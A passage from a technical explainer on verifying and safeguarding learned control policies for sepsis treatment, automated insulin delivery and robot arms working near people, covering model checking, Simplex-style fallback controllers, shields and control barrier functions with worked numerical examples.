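- Under treatment B, the patient moves to the intermediate state with probability 0.4 and dies with probability 0.6.

From the intermediate state, the patient survives with probability 0.8 and dies with probability 0.2. The model checker works backwards from these outcomes:

survival under A = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86

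survival under B = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

No policy in this model can do better than 0.86 or worse than 0.32.

Real patients can also stay in a state or return to an earlier one. Suppose that 10% of patients in the intermediate state are still there four hours later, 70% survive and 20% die. If x is the probability of survival from that state, then x = 0.7 + 0.1x, so x = 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. A large model has one such equation for every state, and the model checker solves them together. To find the best policy, it also selects the treatment in each state that maximizes the probability of survival.

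A developer can compute the probability of reaching an outcome through a particular sequence of states. For example, the probability of surviving without ever entering the intermediate state is 0.3 under A and zero under B. The developer can also require a minimum probability, such as "the probability of eventually surviving is at least 0.8", which A satisfies and B does not.

### The ICU-Sepsis model

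Gross applied this method to a public model that Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas present in *ICU-Sepsis* (2024). They built it from the records of about 17,000 patients in the same Boston database, largely following the AI Clinician's design. The model has 716 states, and Gross added one as the starting point for new patients. Choudhary and colleagues intended the model for comparing learning algorithms and warn against using it to guide treatment.

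Gross used COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies to the model checker Storm, to calculate the limits on what any policy can achieve in the model. "Severe organ dysfunction" here means a score in the top quarter on SOFA, a standard scale of organ failure.

| Outcome | Lowest probability under any policy | Highest probability under any policy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without severe organ dysfunction | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
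| Severe organ dysfunction together with high lactate | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |

The lower limit on survival does not describe the worst possible treatment, because if doctors used a treatment 20 times or fewer in a state, the model replaces its effects with the average effects of the more common treatments there. In the model, a dangerous dose that doctors almost never give is therefore as safe as an average common treatment. This helps explain why choosing treatments at random gives a survival rate of 0.78, the same rate as under the doctors' estimated policy. A developer calculating the probability of harm should forbid the rare treatments or count them as unsafe.

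The property also needs to be chosen carefully. Gross reports that under any policy at least 5.04% of patients die without first reaching severe organ dysfunction, and attributes this minimum to the most favourable policy. But a policy could also lower this figure by causing severe organ dysfunction in patients before they die.

### A policy that matches the best possible score

Gross then trained a neural network to choose among the 25 treatments based on 47 patient measurements. The network first learned to copy the optimal policy that Storm had calculated. It was then trained by reinforcement learning with a shield that replaced every non-optimal choice. Storm calculated a survival probability of 0.8751 for the finished policy, the highest possible.

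The study shows how to analyse a policy, but its training relied on the model's exact solution, so it does not show how to handle a model too large to solve exactly. Fixing the treatments reduced the number of transitions from 112,821 to 35,045 but left all 717 states in the chain.

The analysis showed how the policy uses the two drugs, which the survival score does not. The policy gives neither drug in 32.4% of the states, and 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving either. At some point, 54.1% of patients receive the maximum dose of fluids with no vasopressor.

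Gross also shuffled the values of one measurement at a time to see which changes most affected the policy's choices. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of the states. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a policy could fail in a hospital where doctors choose earlier doses differently.

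The model may have contributed to this shortcut because each state gives the network a fixed set of 47 numbers, the averages for its cluster. The network therefore only has to tell a few hundred combinations apart. Real patients' readings differ from those averages, and Storm's calculation does not cover how the network would respond to them. A verifier like the one used for the surgical policies could check a range of readings around each average.

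### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

Survival alone is a crude measure of safety because it does not show whether a policy makes decisions that any specialist would reject. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied parts of the AMLAS method to the AI Clinician and defined four such decisions. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which is a rough guide to how much fluid the patient needs. All pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury.

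| Situation | Hazardous decision | How often doctors took it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B. Mean blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (3%) |
| C. Mean blood pressure at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluids | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| D. Mean blood pressure at least 75, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid and central venous pressure at least 15 | Maximum fluids | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

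The AI Clinician chose the hazardous option significantly less often than the doctors in situations A, B and D, but the difference in C was not significant. The team then retrained it with a penalty for each hazardous decision, which they set at 30 points by trial and error.

| | Hazardous decisions out of 984,269 | Change from doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | – |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | −6.6% |
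| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | −11.9% |

The doctors' four counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may fall into two categories, but such a round difference suggests an error. If the higher total is correct, the retrained policy's reduction would be about 16%.

The comparison may be unfair to the doctors because, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge, some of the decisions were probably deliberate. For example, doctors may keep blood pressure unusually high after certain brain haemorrhages or leave low pressure untreated in a dying patient.

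The retrained policy recommended more low doses of vasopressor, which Festor and colleagues suggest may be a response to untreated low blood pressure. But any dose above zero avoids the penalty in situation A, even if it is too small to help. The penalty also did not eliminate the hazards, although a shield could block every decision that fits their definitions.

Festor and colleagues also report that retraining lowered the policy's estimated value only slightly, from 99.5 to 90, while the doctors' was 0. These estimates come from the same kind of evaluation on past records. If survival was still worth 100 points, a score of 99.5 would mean almost every patient survived, which is hard to believe.

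The hazard counts cover situations that arose under the doctors' care. A policy in charge of treatment would lead patients into different situations, and a Markov chain can account for this. Gross suggests asking, for example, how likely a policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. This probability would cover a whole stay rather than a single decision.

The states would have to separate patients at the hazard thresholds for this calculation. A cluster with an average blood pressure of 60 may include patients at 50, and the model checker would not count those patients as being in situation A.

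### An exact answer from estimated probabilities

Storm's figure of 0.8751 is exact for the ICU-Sepsis table, but the probabilities in the table are estimates. Choudhary and colleagues calculate each one by dividing the number of times a treatment led from one state to another by the number of times doctors used that treatment in the first state. If 16 of 20 patients survive, the estimate is 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92.

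Searching for the best policy makes the error worse, because it tends to select treatments that did well by luck. Suppose a state has ten treatments, each with a true survival rate of 80%. If doctors tried each treatment on six patients, there would be a 95% chance that every patient survived on at least one of them. With 21 patients per treatment, the chance would be 9%.

ICU-Sepsis shows this effect. Choudhary and colleagues normally allow a treatment only if the records contain more than 20 uses of it in that state, and the best policy has a survival rate of 88%. With a threshold of 5, as in the AI Clinician, the rate rises to 96%, although only 77% of the real patients survived. They suspect that the policy exploits rare treatments that happened to turn out well. The stricter threshold reduces this bias but may not remove it. Developers can check for bias by finding the policy with one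 group of patients and calculating its survival probability from a table based on another.

An interval model accounts for the uncertainty by replacing each probability with a range. The model checker then finds the worst and best results that any values within the ranges could produce. Suppose the estimates for the starting state in Gross's example came from 100 patients per treatment, and those for the intermediate state from 20 patients.

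| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of moving to the intermediate state | 0.60 to 0.78 | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| Probability of surviving from there | 0.58 to 0.92 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Overall survival | 0.67 to 0.95 | 0.18 to 0.46 |

The lowest figure for treatment A, for example, is 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.58 ≈ 0.67. The survival rate of 0.86 is now very uncertain, but treatment A is better than treatment B throughout the ranges. A requirement that the survival rate be at least 0.8 would remain unproved.

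A developer can also choose the policy with the best worst case. A treatment that saved six out of six patients has a lower limit of about 0.61 on its probability of survival, whereas one that saved 170 out of 200 has a lower limit of about 0.79. The policy would therefore select the second treatment despite its lower observed survival rate.

The guarantee holds only if every range is correct. With three ranges at 95% confidence each, the overall confidence may be as low as 85%. A model with 100,000 estimated probabilities would need ranges more than two and a half times as wide to keep the overall confidence at 95%, and the resulting range for the probability of harm might be too wide to be useful. Developers can instead draw thousands of plausible tables that fit the counts, solve each one and report the spread. This usually gives a narrower range, but it is a statistical estimate rather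 than a worst-case bound. Developers can also resample the patients and repeat the whole process, including the clustering, which would expose the instability that Gottesman and colleagues found.

None of these methods corrects for differences between patients that the states leave out. Suppose a drug raises survival from 90% to 95% in mild cases and from 40% to 50% in severe ones, but a single state contains 100 patients of each kind. Doctors give the drug to 10 of the mild cases and 90 of the severe ones. Of the treated patients, 54.5% survive, compared with 85% of the untreated, so a helpful drug would appear very harmful in the model. More such records would only narrow the range around the wrong answer. Developers can include the severity of illness in the state if the hospital recorded it. Otherwise, they need a trial that assigns the drug at random, so that severe cases are equally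 likely to receive it or go without.

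## Insulin delivery: limiting a network that has not been verified

Insulin researchers, unlike sepsis researchers, have equations for how the body responds to the drug, so a developer might hope to verify an insulin network directly. Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried this with a small network that predicts glucose over the next 30 minutes. They trained it on simulated patients by supervised learning, and its typical error was only 3 mg/dL. They then expressed some basic physiology as formal properties, for example that a large meal raises glucose and that glucose changes by at most 40 mg/dL in five minutes. The network violated every property they checked. Some properties held after the team narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds, but one proof for a larger network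 took 16 days.

The alternative is to leave the network unverified and limit what it can do. A fixed cap on insulin is crude, because the safe amount depends on the patient's glucose and next meal. Researchers have therefore paired the network with a simpler controller they trust.

### Why stopping the pump is a weak brake

Injected insulin can take up to six hours to act fully, and nothing can remove it. If a controller gives too much, it can only stop the pump, and the patient has to eat sugar to raise their blood glucose.

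Suppose that one unit of insulin eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and that the patient needs 0.8 units an hour to balance the glucose the body releases between meals. Without insulin, glucose would rise by 40 mg/dL an hour. If half the active insulin is used up every 1.4 hours, and b units are active when the pump stops, glucose after t hours is

G(t) = G₀ − 50b(1 − e^(−0.5t)) + 40t,

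where G₀ is the level when the pump stops. At the normal background rate, 1.6 units are active. If more than that is active, glucose keeps falling until only 1.6 units are left.

| Active insulin when the pump stops | Further fall in glucose | Time to the lowest point | Lowest safe level at which to stop, for a minimum of 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 units | 9 mg/dL | 54 minutes | 79 mg/dL |
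| 4 units | 47 mg/dL | 1 hour 50 minutes | 117 mg/dL |
| 6 units | 114 mg/dL | 2 hours 39 minutes | 184 mg/dL |

With 4 units of insulin active, the controller has to stop the pump while glucose is still at a healthy 117 mg/dL. If it waited until the reading was 70, glucose would fall to 23, which could kill the patient.

Blocking insulin at a fixed glucose threshold can also cause high glucose. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such a rule on several learned policies for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The rule cut one policy's low-glucose events from 12.43% to 1.83%. But it raised another policy's high-glucose events from 1.99% to 14.17% and reduced that policy's time in the healthy range from 78.7% to 73.2%. A good fallback rule has to account for where glucose is heading, which depends on the insulin already in the body.

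### Two controllers and a rule for switching

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in general, has three parts. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, runs the system most of the time. A simple fallback controller can keep the system safe if it takes over in time. A switching rule checks each action the advanced controller proposes and hands control to the fallback when necessary.

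The rule depends on whether a state is recoverable, meaning that the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. For a rover whose fallback is to brake, a state is recoverable if the rover can stop before reaching the nearest obstacle. For an insulin pump whose fallback is to switch off, a state is recoverable if glucose will stay above the minimum without further insulin.

The safety argument is a proof by invariant, like the one for vancomycin. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the network's action leads to another recoverable state, the system carries it out. Otherwise the fallback acts, and by definition its action also leads to a recoverable state. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state, however bad the network is. The proof assumes that the model predicts the next state correctly and that the designers have identified the recoverable states correctly.

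*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applies this design to an artificial pancreas. The patient model consists of three linear equations for glucose, insulin in the blood and insulin under the skin. It covers only the background insulin that a patient needs between meals. Before each action, the switching rule simulates the patient with the pump off until glucose starts to rise again. If glucose falls below 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL) in the simulation, the pump stops.

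In the original Simplex design, the fallback stayed in control after a switch. Phan and colleagues instead retrained the network by reinforcement learning while the pump was off, penalizing each unrecoverable action it proposed. The network regained control once a simulation showed that it would not trigger another switch within ten time steps.

They deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The fallback had to take over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the next 9,600. They also tested the network without the fallback, before and after retraining, from 1,000 random starting states. It reached an unrecoverable state in every run before retraining and in none afterwards. By the rule of three, the absence of failures in the 1,000 runs after retraining gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3% per run, for patients whom the three equations describe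 exactly.

A related experiment on balancing a pendulum showed why the penalty matters. When the team replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one and trained the network only on the replacements, the network failed in all 1,000 tests. It had never learned the consequences of its own bad actions. A developer who trains a policy behind a safety layer therefore cannot assume that the policy will be safe without that layer.

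### GlucOS: a limit of three hours' insulin

The recoverability check needs a patient model accurate enough to predict the lowest glucose level. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) instead limits how far a network can depart from a trusted controller. The paper reasons that all correct controllers deliver the same amount of insulin over a long enough period, because food and the body's own glucose determine the need, and that they differ only in timing. A network that predicts a meal can start the insulin earlier, but it should not get too far ahead of the trusted controller.

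GlucOS is an iPhone app that reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and commands an insulin pump. Its network predicts meals, and its trusted controller is a conventional feedback controller that uses only measured glucose and past insulin doses. At each reading, the app compares the total insulin that each would have delivered over the past three hours. The network's total can exceed the trusted controller's by at most three hours of background insulin, which is 2.4 units for a patient who needs 0.8 units an hour. The app reduces any command that would exceed this limit. The network was not trained by reinforcement learning, but the limit would work in the same way for a policy that was.

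If the predicted meal never comes, the body's own glucose production gradually uses up the extra insulin. Glucose can still fall too low in the meantime, as Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge. If the patient in the table above received all 2.4 units at once, on top of the usual 1.6, glucose would fall by 47 mg/dL. It would drop from 110 to 63, which is a mild low, or from 90 to 43, which is dangerous. The limit makes a wrong prediction less harmful but does not keep glucose above any particular level.

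### Proofs and checks in GlucOS

The team translated important parts of the app into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved properties of key functions in the insulin delivery path and the security mechanisms. These functions include the core dose calculation, which takes 25 lines of code, compared with 1,192 in an established open-source system. The paper does not list the others. The team found nine bugs, all outside the core algorithms, in places such as the user settings. They copied the corrected code back into the app by hand and used tests to check that the two versions matched.

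These proofs are about the software. They do not cover the network's predictions or show that the trusted controller keeps a patient's glucose in range.

A separate check, which the team calls the biological invariant, compares the patient's actual change in glucose with the change the app calculates from recent insulin. It is a runtime monitor rather than a true invariant, because a patient's body can violate it at any time. If glucose falls faster than expected by less than 30 mg/dL an hour, the app raises its glucose target by up to 10 mg/dL. If the difference is 30 or more, the app stops the insulin. If this lasts for more than two hours, it alerts the patient and switches to manual dosing.

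Venugopalan and colleagues tested the three-hour limit on 21 virtual patients. The table shows the share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| Age group | Trusted controller alone | Network without the limit | Network with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Adolescents | 82.0% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Children | 77.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |

The limit reduced the network's benefit only slightly for adults and children, but it removed most of the benefit for adolescents. When a malicious network overdosed the patients, average time in range was 78.2% with the limit and zero without it. A second safeguard, which compares the commands reaching the pump with those the app issued, detected every manipulated command in a bench test.

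Seven people with type 1 diabetes used GlucOS, but only one let it control his insulin. In his first week with the network, he spent 97.2% of the time in range, compared with 96.3% on the trusted controller, and his time below 70 mg/dL fell from 0.67% to zero. But 0.67% of a week is about 68 minutes, so one week is weak evidence about the risk of low glucose. Over a later 90-day period, the biological invariant was violated 9% of the time, for at most 65 minutes in a row. He and the researchers reviewed one week of these violations and traced all five that lasted half an hour or more to exercise.

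The other six people used only an alert that predicts low glucose 15 minutes ahead. Their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6% over two months. There was no control group, and their insulin did not depend on the network, so this result does not show whether learned dosing is safe.

### A proved range and a search for failures

GlucOS has no proof that glucose stays within a range. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, May 2026) gives one, but for a hand-designed controller rather than a learned policy. The patient model tracks glucose, insulin in the blood and the delayed effect of that insulin on glucose. The controller works backwards from glucose, choosing a target for the insulin effect, then a target for insulin in the blood, and finally a pump rate.

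The proof shows that glucose cannot cross either edge of the range from 70 to 180 mg/dL. At the upper edge, insulin must lower glucose faster than the largest allowed meal raises it. At the lower edge the pump is off, and the body's natural tendency to return to its usual level must outweigh the insulin that is still acting. With the paper's average values and a usual level of 80 mg/dL, this requires

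remaining insulin effect < 0.028 × (80 − 70) / 70 = 0.004 per minute.

The guarantee has no time limit. It covers every patient whose parameters lie within stated ranges, every meal up to a maximum rate, and every estimation error up to a maximum size. But Singh and colleagues leave the maximum meal rate as a symbol without a value, so the paper does not show how large a meal the proof covers.

The error limits are set at three standard deviations of the estimates. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, 0.27% of them would exceed these limits. With an estimate every five minutes, that is about three errors every four days.

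On the three-variable model, glucose stayed in range 100% of the time, including in 300 three-day simulations with varied patients and meals. The team then tried the controller on a more realistic 13-variable simulator, which the proof does not cover. With three meals a day, six virtual patients spent an average of 93.40% of the time in range. None fell below 70 mg/dL, but all six rose above 180, three of them even while fasting. The proved upper limit therefore did not hold on this simulator. The proof leaves out delays in insulin absorption from under the skin and in sensor readings, both of which make a controller respond late.

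In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) looked for failures in an insulin policy trained by reinforcement learning. They grouped similar states into a small graph and checked it with the model checker Storm. They then ran the policy from the riskiest states and altered those states to make them less like the recorded data.

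Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each of three tasks, including insulin dosing. For dosing, an existing search tool called DRLFuzz found the most violations, 100, but they were close to the recorded data, with an average distance of 5.8 on a statistical scale. The new method's violations were more than 49 away from the data and about twice as varied, with an average distance of 71.5 between them, compared with 35.0 for DRLFuzz.

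The graph copied the policy poorly, matching its action in only 37% of the dosing states. If Storm found no violations in the graph, that would be weak evidence that the policy is safe, and the policy might not commit a violation that Storm did find. The search also counts a violation whenever a learned estimate of risk exceeds a threshold, so developers would have to replay each case in the simulator to confirm that glucose leaves the safe range.

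Le and colleagues tested a shield on their two navigation tasks but not on insulin delivery, where delayed effects make a shield harder to train. The Glycemic Safety Tube might serve as the fallback in such a shield. The shield would then have to switch to it while insulin levels were still within the limits that the theorem requires at the start.

### Sensor faults, illness, exercise and meals

The three designs that limit insulin make different assumptions about the patient and the sensor.

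| | Neural Simplex | GlucOS | Glycemic Safety Tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor faults | Assumes exact knowledge of glucose and insulin levels | Allows for the manufacturer's stated error, but not for a faulty sensor | Assumes that errors stay within fixed limits |
| Illness | Not modelled | No specific protection if illness raises the need for insulin | Covered only if the patient's parameters stay in range |
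| Exercise | Not modelled | Stops insulin after glucose falls unexpectedly fast | Covered only if the patient's parameters stay in range |
| Unannounced meals | Excluded | Limits the insulin given for a meal that never comes, but not high glucose after a real one | Covered up to a maximum rate, in the three-variable model |

Sensor faults are especially serious because they can defeat several safeguards at once. If a sensor always read 60 mg/dL too high, both controllers in GlucOS would give too much insulin. The biological invariant might not detect the fault, since it checks changes in glucose, which a constant error does not affect.

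Exercise and illness are also hard to test in simulation. Bagheri and colleagues generated their data with a widely used simulator, but the data contained no exercise, and the team could not tell whether the data represented illness. Only 0.11% of the glucose readings were low.

### Trials in people

Few people have received insulin doses chosen by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported a proof-of-concept trial of such a policy in 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The policy recommended insulin injections and did not control a pump.

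A trial at the University of Virginia added a learned component to an existing automatic controller. According to UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025), the FDA allowed the trial partly on the basis of simulations. Sixteen adults were to use the original controller at home for a week, try both versions under supervision, and then use the new version at home for a week with remote monitoring. CenterWatch's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* still listed the trial as recruiting in May 2025, and no results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

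The plan would give about 3,000 hours of use with the learned component. If no dangerous event occurred in that time, the rule of three would show only that such events happen less than about once in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous use.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found seven, mostly small and short. None of the system types it lists is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. One trial tested a network that closely reproduces the doses of a conventional controller. Six adults used it for a week and, without announcing meals, kept their glucose in range 67.7% of the time. In another trial, described in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a neural-network controller used one-sixth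 of the computation of the established controller and kept glucose in range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the established one.

Other learned policies have been tested only on records or simulated patients. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports that a policy trained on 5,228 patients' records scored better than clinicians. The scores were estimated from past treatment, so they have the same weakness as the AI Clinician's. The FDA's special controls would require clinical data for any learned pump controller. For comparison, Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D* reports that the pump maker Insulet plans to enrol up to 350 adults in its main trial of a system that does not need users to announce meals.

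## Robot arms and humanoids near people: blocking unsafe actions

A robot arm can stop in well under a second, so checking each proposed movement may be enough to keep people safe, without verifying the network itself. An insulin pump is harder to make safe because the drug keeps acting after the pump stops. The check on movements also needs a safe action to fall back on, which a walking humanoid may not have.

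### How a shield decides what to block

A shield does much the same job as the switching rule in the Simplex architecture. It works in four steps:

1. Developers write a model of whatever matters for safety, such as positions and speeds, and mark the states that count as harm.
2. They calculate backwards from those states to find every state from which the robot can no longer avoid harm. The remaining states form the winning region.
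3. Before each action, the shield computes where the action could lead. The action is safe if every possible result lies in the winning region.
4. If the action is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one.

Suppose a robot moves along a track divided into cells and can change its speed by at most one cell per step. If it has just moved three cells, it must move at least two on the next step and one on the step after, so it needs three free cells ahead. With only two, it has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a collision.

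Suppose the robot has just moved two cells and has five free cells ahead, and the policy proposes speeding up to three cells per step. That would leave two free cells when the robot needs three, so the shield blocks the action. Staying at two would leave three free cells when it needs only one, so the shield can substitute that action.

Because people and other machines also move, Könighofer and colleagues treat them as an opponent in a game. An action is safe only if the robot can stay in the winning region whatever the opponent does. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model, and current methods can handle billions of states.

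When every action carries some risk, the shield can allow any action that still lets the robot keep the chance of harm within a limit. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate a weakness of this rule with a limit of 10% over four steps and a risky action that causes harm 10% of the time. The shield allows the risky action at every step because it counts only future risk, calculated as if the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards. Taking the risky action four times in a row has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of causing harm.

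### Shields in training and in operation

A shield protects people from a trained policy in operation, and during training it also lets the policy learn by trial and error without causing harm. However, shielding during training affects what the policy learns. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. With a post-shield, developers have to credit the reward to the action the robot carried out. Otherwise, the policy might propose swinging the arm through a person and get a good reward because the shield stopped the arm.

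Könighofer and colleagues tested pre-shields on a simulated drone that delivers a package among buildings in gusty wind. With a shield that allowed no risk, the drone took a longer route, which lowered its reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps led to faster learning and higher rewards than the zero-risk shield or no shield.

Their review also describes the limitations of shielding. Developers have to write a correct model, and the robot has to identify its current state. A shield that keeps an arm out of occupied spaces depends on the vision system to detect the people in them. A strict shield may prevent a policy from exploring enough to find the best behaviour. Realistic models may have too many states to compute a shield. If no safe action exists, developers can only relax the safety requirement.

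### Control barrier functions

A list of states is awkward for a robot whose joints move continuously. A control barrier function replaces the list with a formula, h(x), that is zero or more when the state is safe. A verifier can check similar formulas before deployment, but here a filter applies the formula to every action while the robot is running. Each action must satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − a) × h(now),

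where a is between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, the right-hand side is never negative, so h never becomes negative either.

The value of a determines how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin. If h is the distance to a wall and a is 0.1, a robot 50 centimetres away must still be at least 45 centimetres away after one step and 40.5 after two. With a = 1, it could reach the wall in one step, while with a = 0 it could never get closer.

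The filter makes the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies the condition. Suppose the robot at 50 centimetres makes ten decisions a second, and its policy proposes moving forward at 1 metre a second and sideways at 0.3. The condition lets the distance shrink by at most 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so the robot can move forward at no more than 0.5 metres a second. The filter halves the forward speed and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

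This example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A real robot moving fast towards a nearby wall might have no action that satisfies the condition, so h must also account for its stopping distance. Developers must prove that a suitable action always exists. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, note that filters for robot arms often use candidate formulas without such a proof, so these filters give no formal guarantee.

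### When the robot has to start braking

Suppose a robot moves towards a person at 1 metre per second while the person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows down at 2 metres per second squared.

- During the reaction time, the robot travels 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 metres.
- Braking takes 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 seconds and another 1² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres.
- The robot therefore travels 0.35 metres in 0.6 seconds.
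- In the same time, the person covers 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 metres.

The filter must act when they are still 0.35 + 0.96 = 1.31 metres apart. For any robot speed v, the same calculation gives

h = distance − (0.16 + 0.9v + 0.25v²).

| Robot speed | Distance at which the filter must act |
|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.40 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.67 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.31 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.96 m |

At 1 metre a second, the person's movement accounts for almost three-quarters of the distance. Better brakes help mainly by giving the person less time to approach. The guarantee depends on the assumed walking speed. If the person ran at 3 metres a second and the filter acted at 1.31 metres, the robot would still be moving at about half a metre a second when the person reached it.

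### Learning on robot arms near people

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has built shields for robot arms on this principle. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) trained a simulated six-joint arm to reach target positions while a person worked at the same table. The policy chose a new movement five times a second, and the shield checked it 250 times a second.

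At each check, the shield plans one short step of the intended movement followed by a complete stop. It then calculates everywhere the arm and the person could be until the arm has stopped. If the two regions do not overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the stop planned at the last successful check. The arm starts at rest and always has a checked way to stop, so by induction it is never moving when a person touches it. The proof assumes that no part of the person's body moves faster than 2 metres a second and that sensors locate the person within a known error.

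In tests with random targets, the arm without a shield had a dangerous collision in about 20% of runs. The shielded arm had none, and both reached the target in about 65% of runs. In about 10% of the shielded runs, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, which the guarantee allows. In a harder test where the person blocked the direct route, the unshielded policy still collided in about 25% of runs late in training and never learned to reach the target. The shielded policy learned to go around the person.

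The person's movements came from a single recording, with small changes to the starting time and place. The safety proof does not depend on that recording, but the success rates do.

Frequent emergency stops make a robot slow and jerky. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023), a shielded arm in a similar simulation needed an emergency stop in 2.5% of the policy's steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training. Two methods cut the rate to about 0.25%, or from ten interventions to one in a full 400-step run. Both check each of the policy's actions in full before the arm starts it and replace any that might trigger a stop, one with a random safe action and the other with a safe action close to the original. Random replacement did not reduce performance, and choosing a nearby action reduced it only slightly.

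Penalising interventions was much less effective. On a separate navigation benchmark, a penalty of 0.01 made no difference, and a penalty of 0.1 made the policy avoid the shield so strongly that it neglected its task. The team also ran its trained policies on a real arm, where the new methods gave smoother movement and fewer interventions.

### Allowing gentle contact

A robot arm that must stop before any contact gets little done beside a busy worker. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) instead let the arm touch people if the impact has too little energy to injure them. The energy limit depends on whether the arm could trap a body part, for example against the table. For a sharp edge against a hand, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away and 0.02 joules if it can't. Their arm had an effective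 mass of 4.26 kilograms at the point of contact, so the limits correspond to speeds of about 0.42 and 0.10 metres a second.

Researchers recorded six people doing five tasks and simulated how far a robot arm would get under several safety rules, compared with an arm that never slowed down.

| Safety rule | Average share of the movement completed, blunt tool |
|---|---|
| Stop if the person is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
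| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% |
| Limit the energy of contact | 92.6% |

On a real arm, the energy limit allowed 93.7% of the movement, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last safe moment. These tests used a fixed pick-and-place movement, so they show how much the shield restricts the arm but not how well a learned policy works with it. The team also measured the force of 100 collisions that simulated trapping a body part, and the energy of 150 collisions with a swinging pendulum. None exceeded its limit.

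The guarantee covers the initial impact. A separate force sensor, which reacts within 0.1 seconds, has to stop the arm from continuing to squeeze. The proof also assumes that people approach no faster than 1.6 metres a second, that they do not push themselves into the arm, and that the system has data on every fixed surface the arm could trap them against. The researchers located people with a motion-tracking system, which a hospital or workshop would rarely have.

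Beaudin and colleagues use a shield that doesn't need a formula designed for each new robot. It samples arm positions near the current one, checks them for collisions in a simulator and removes the parts of the surrounding region where collisions occur. If the policy's action would take the arm outside the remaining region, the shield shortens the movement but keeps its direction. The shield reduced performance less than half as much as an existing safeguard did.

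The guarantee assumes that nothing near the arm moves while it acts, so it doesn't cover most work beside people. It is also statistical, with 99.5% confidence that collisions occupy at most 2% of the region's volume. As with the kidney policies' violation rates, this is not a 2% chance of collision. The paper's formula requires about 2,100 samples per check at these settings, but its table lists 1,024, so the full guarantee may not have held in the tests, although collisions were rarer than expected.

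### When the brakes are uncertain

To calculate when to brake, a robot needs an estimate of its braking strength. If the estimate is too low, the robot stops too early, and if it is too high, the safety proof is invalid. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, prove a shield safe for a range of possible values and then narrow the range as measurements arrive.

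Their main example is a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. The train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the acceleration that the controller requests and θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking it can request, the train is sure to slow down by at least

(lowest possible θ) × B − (highest possible φ).

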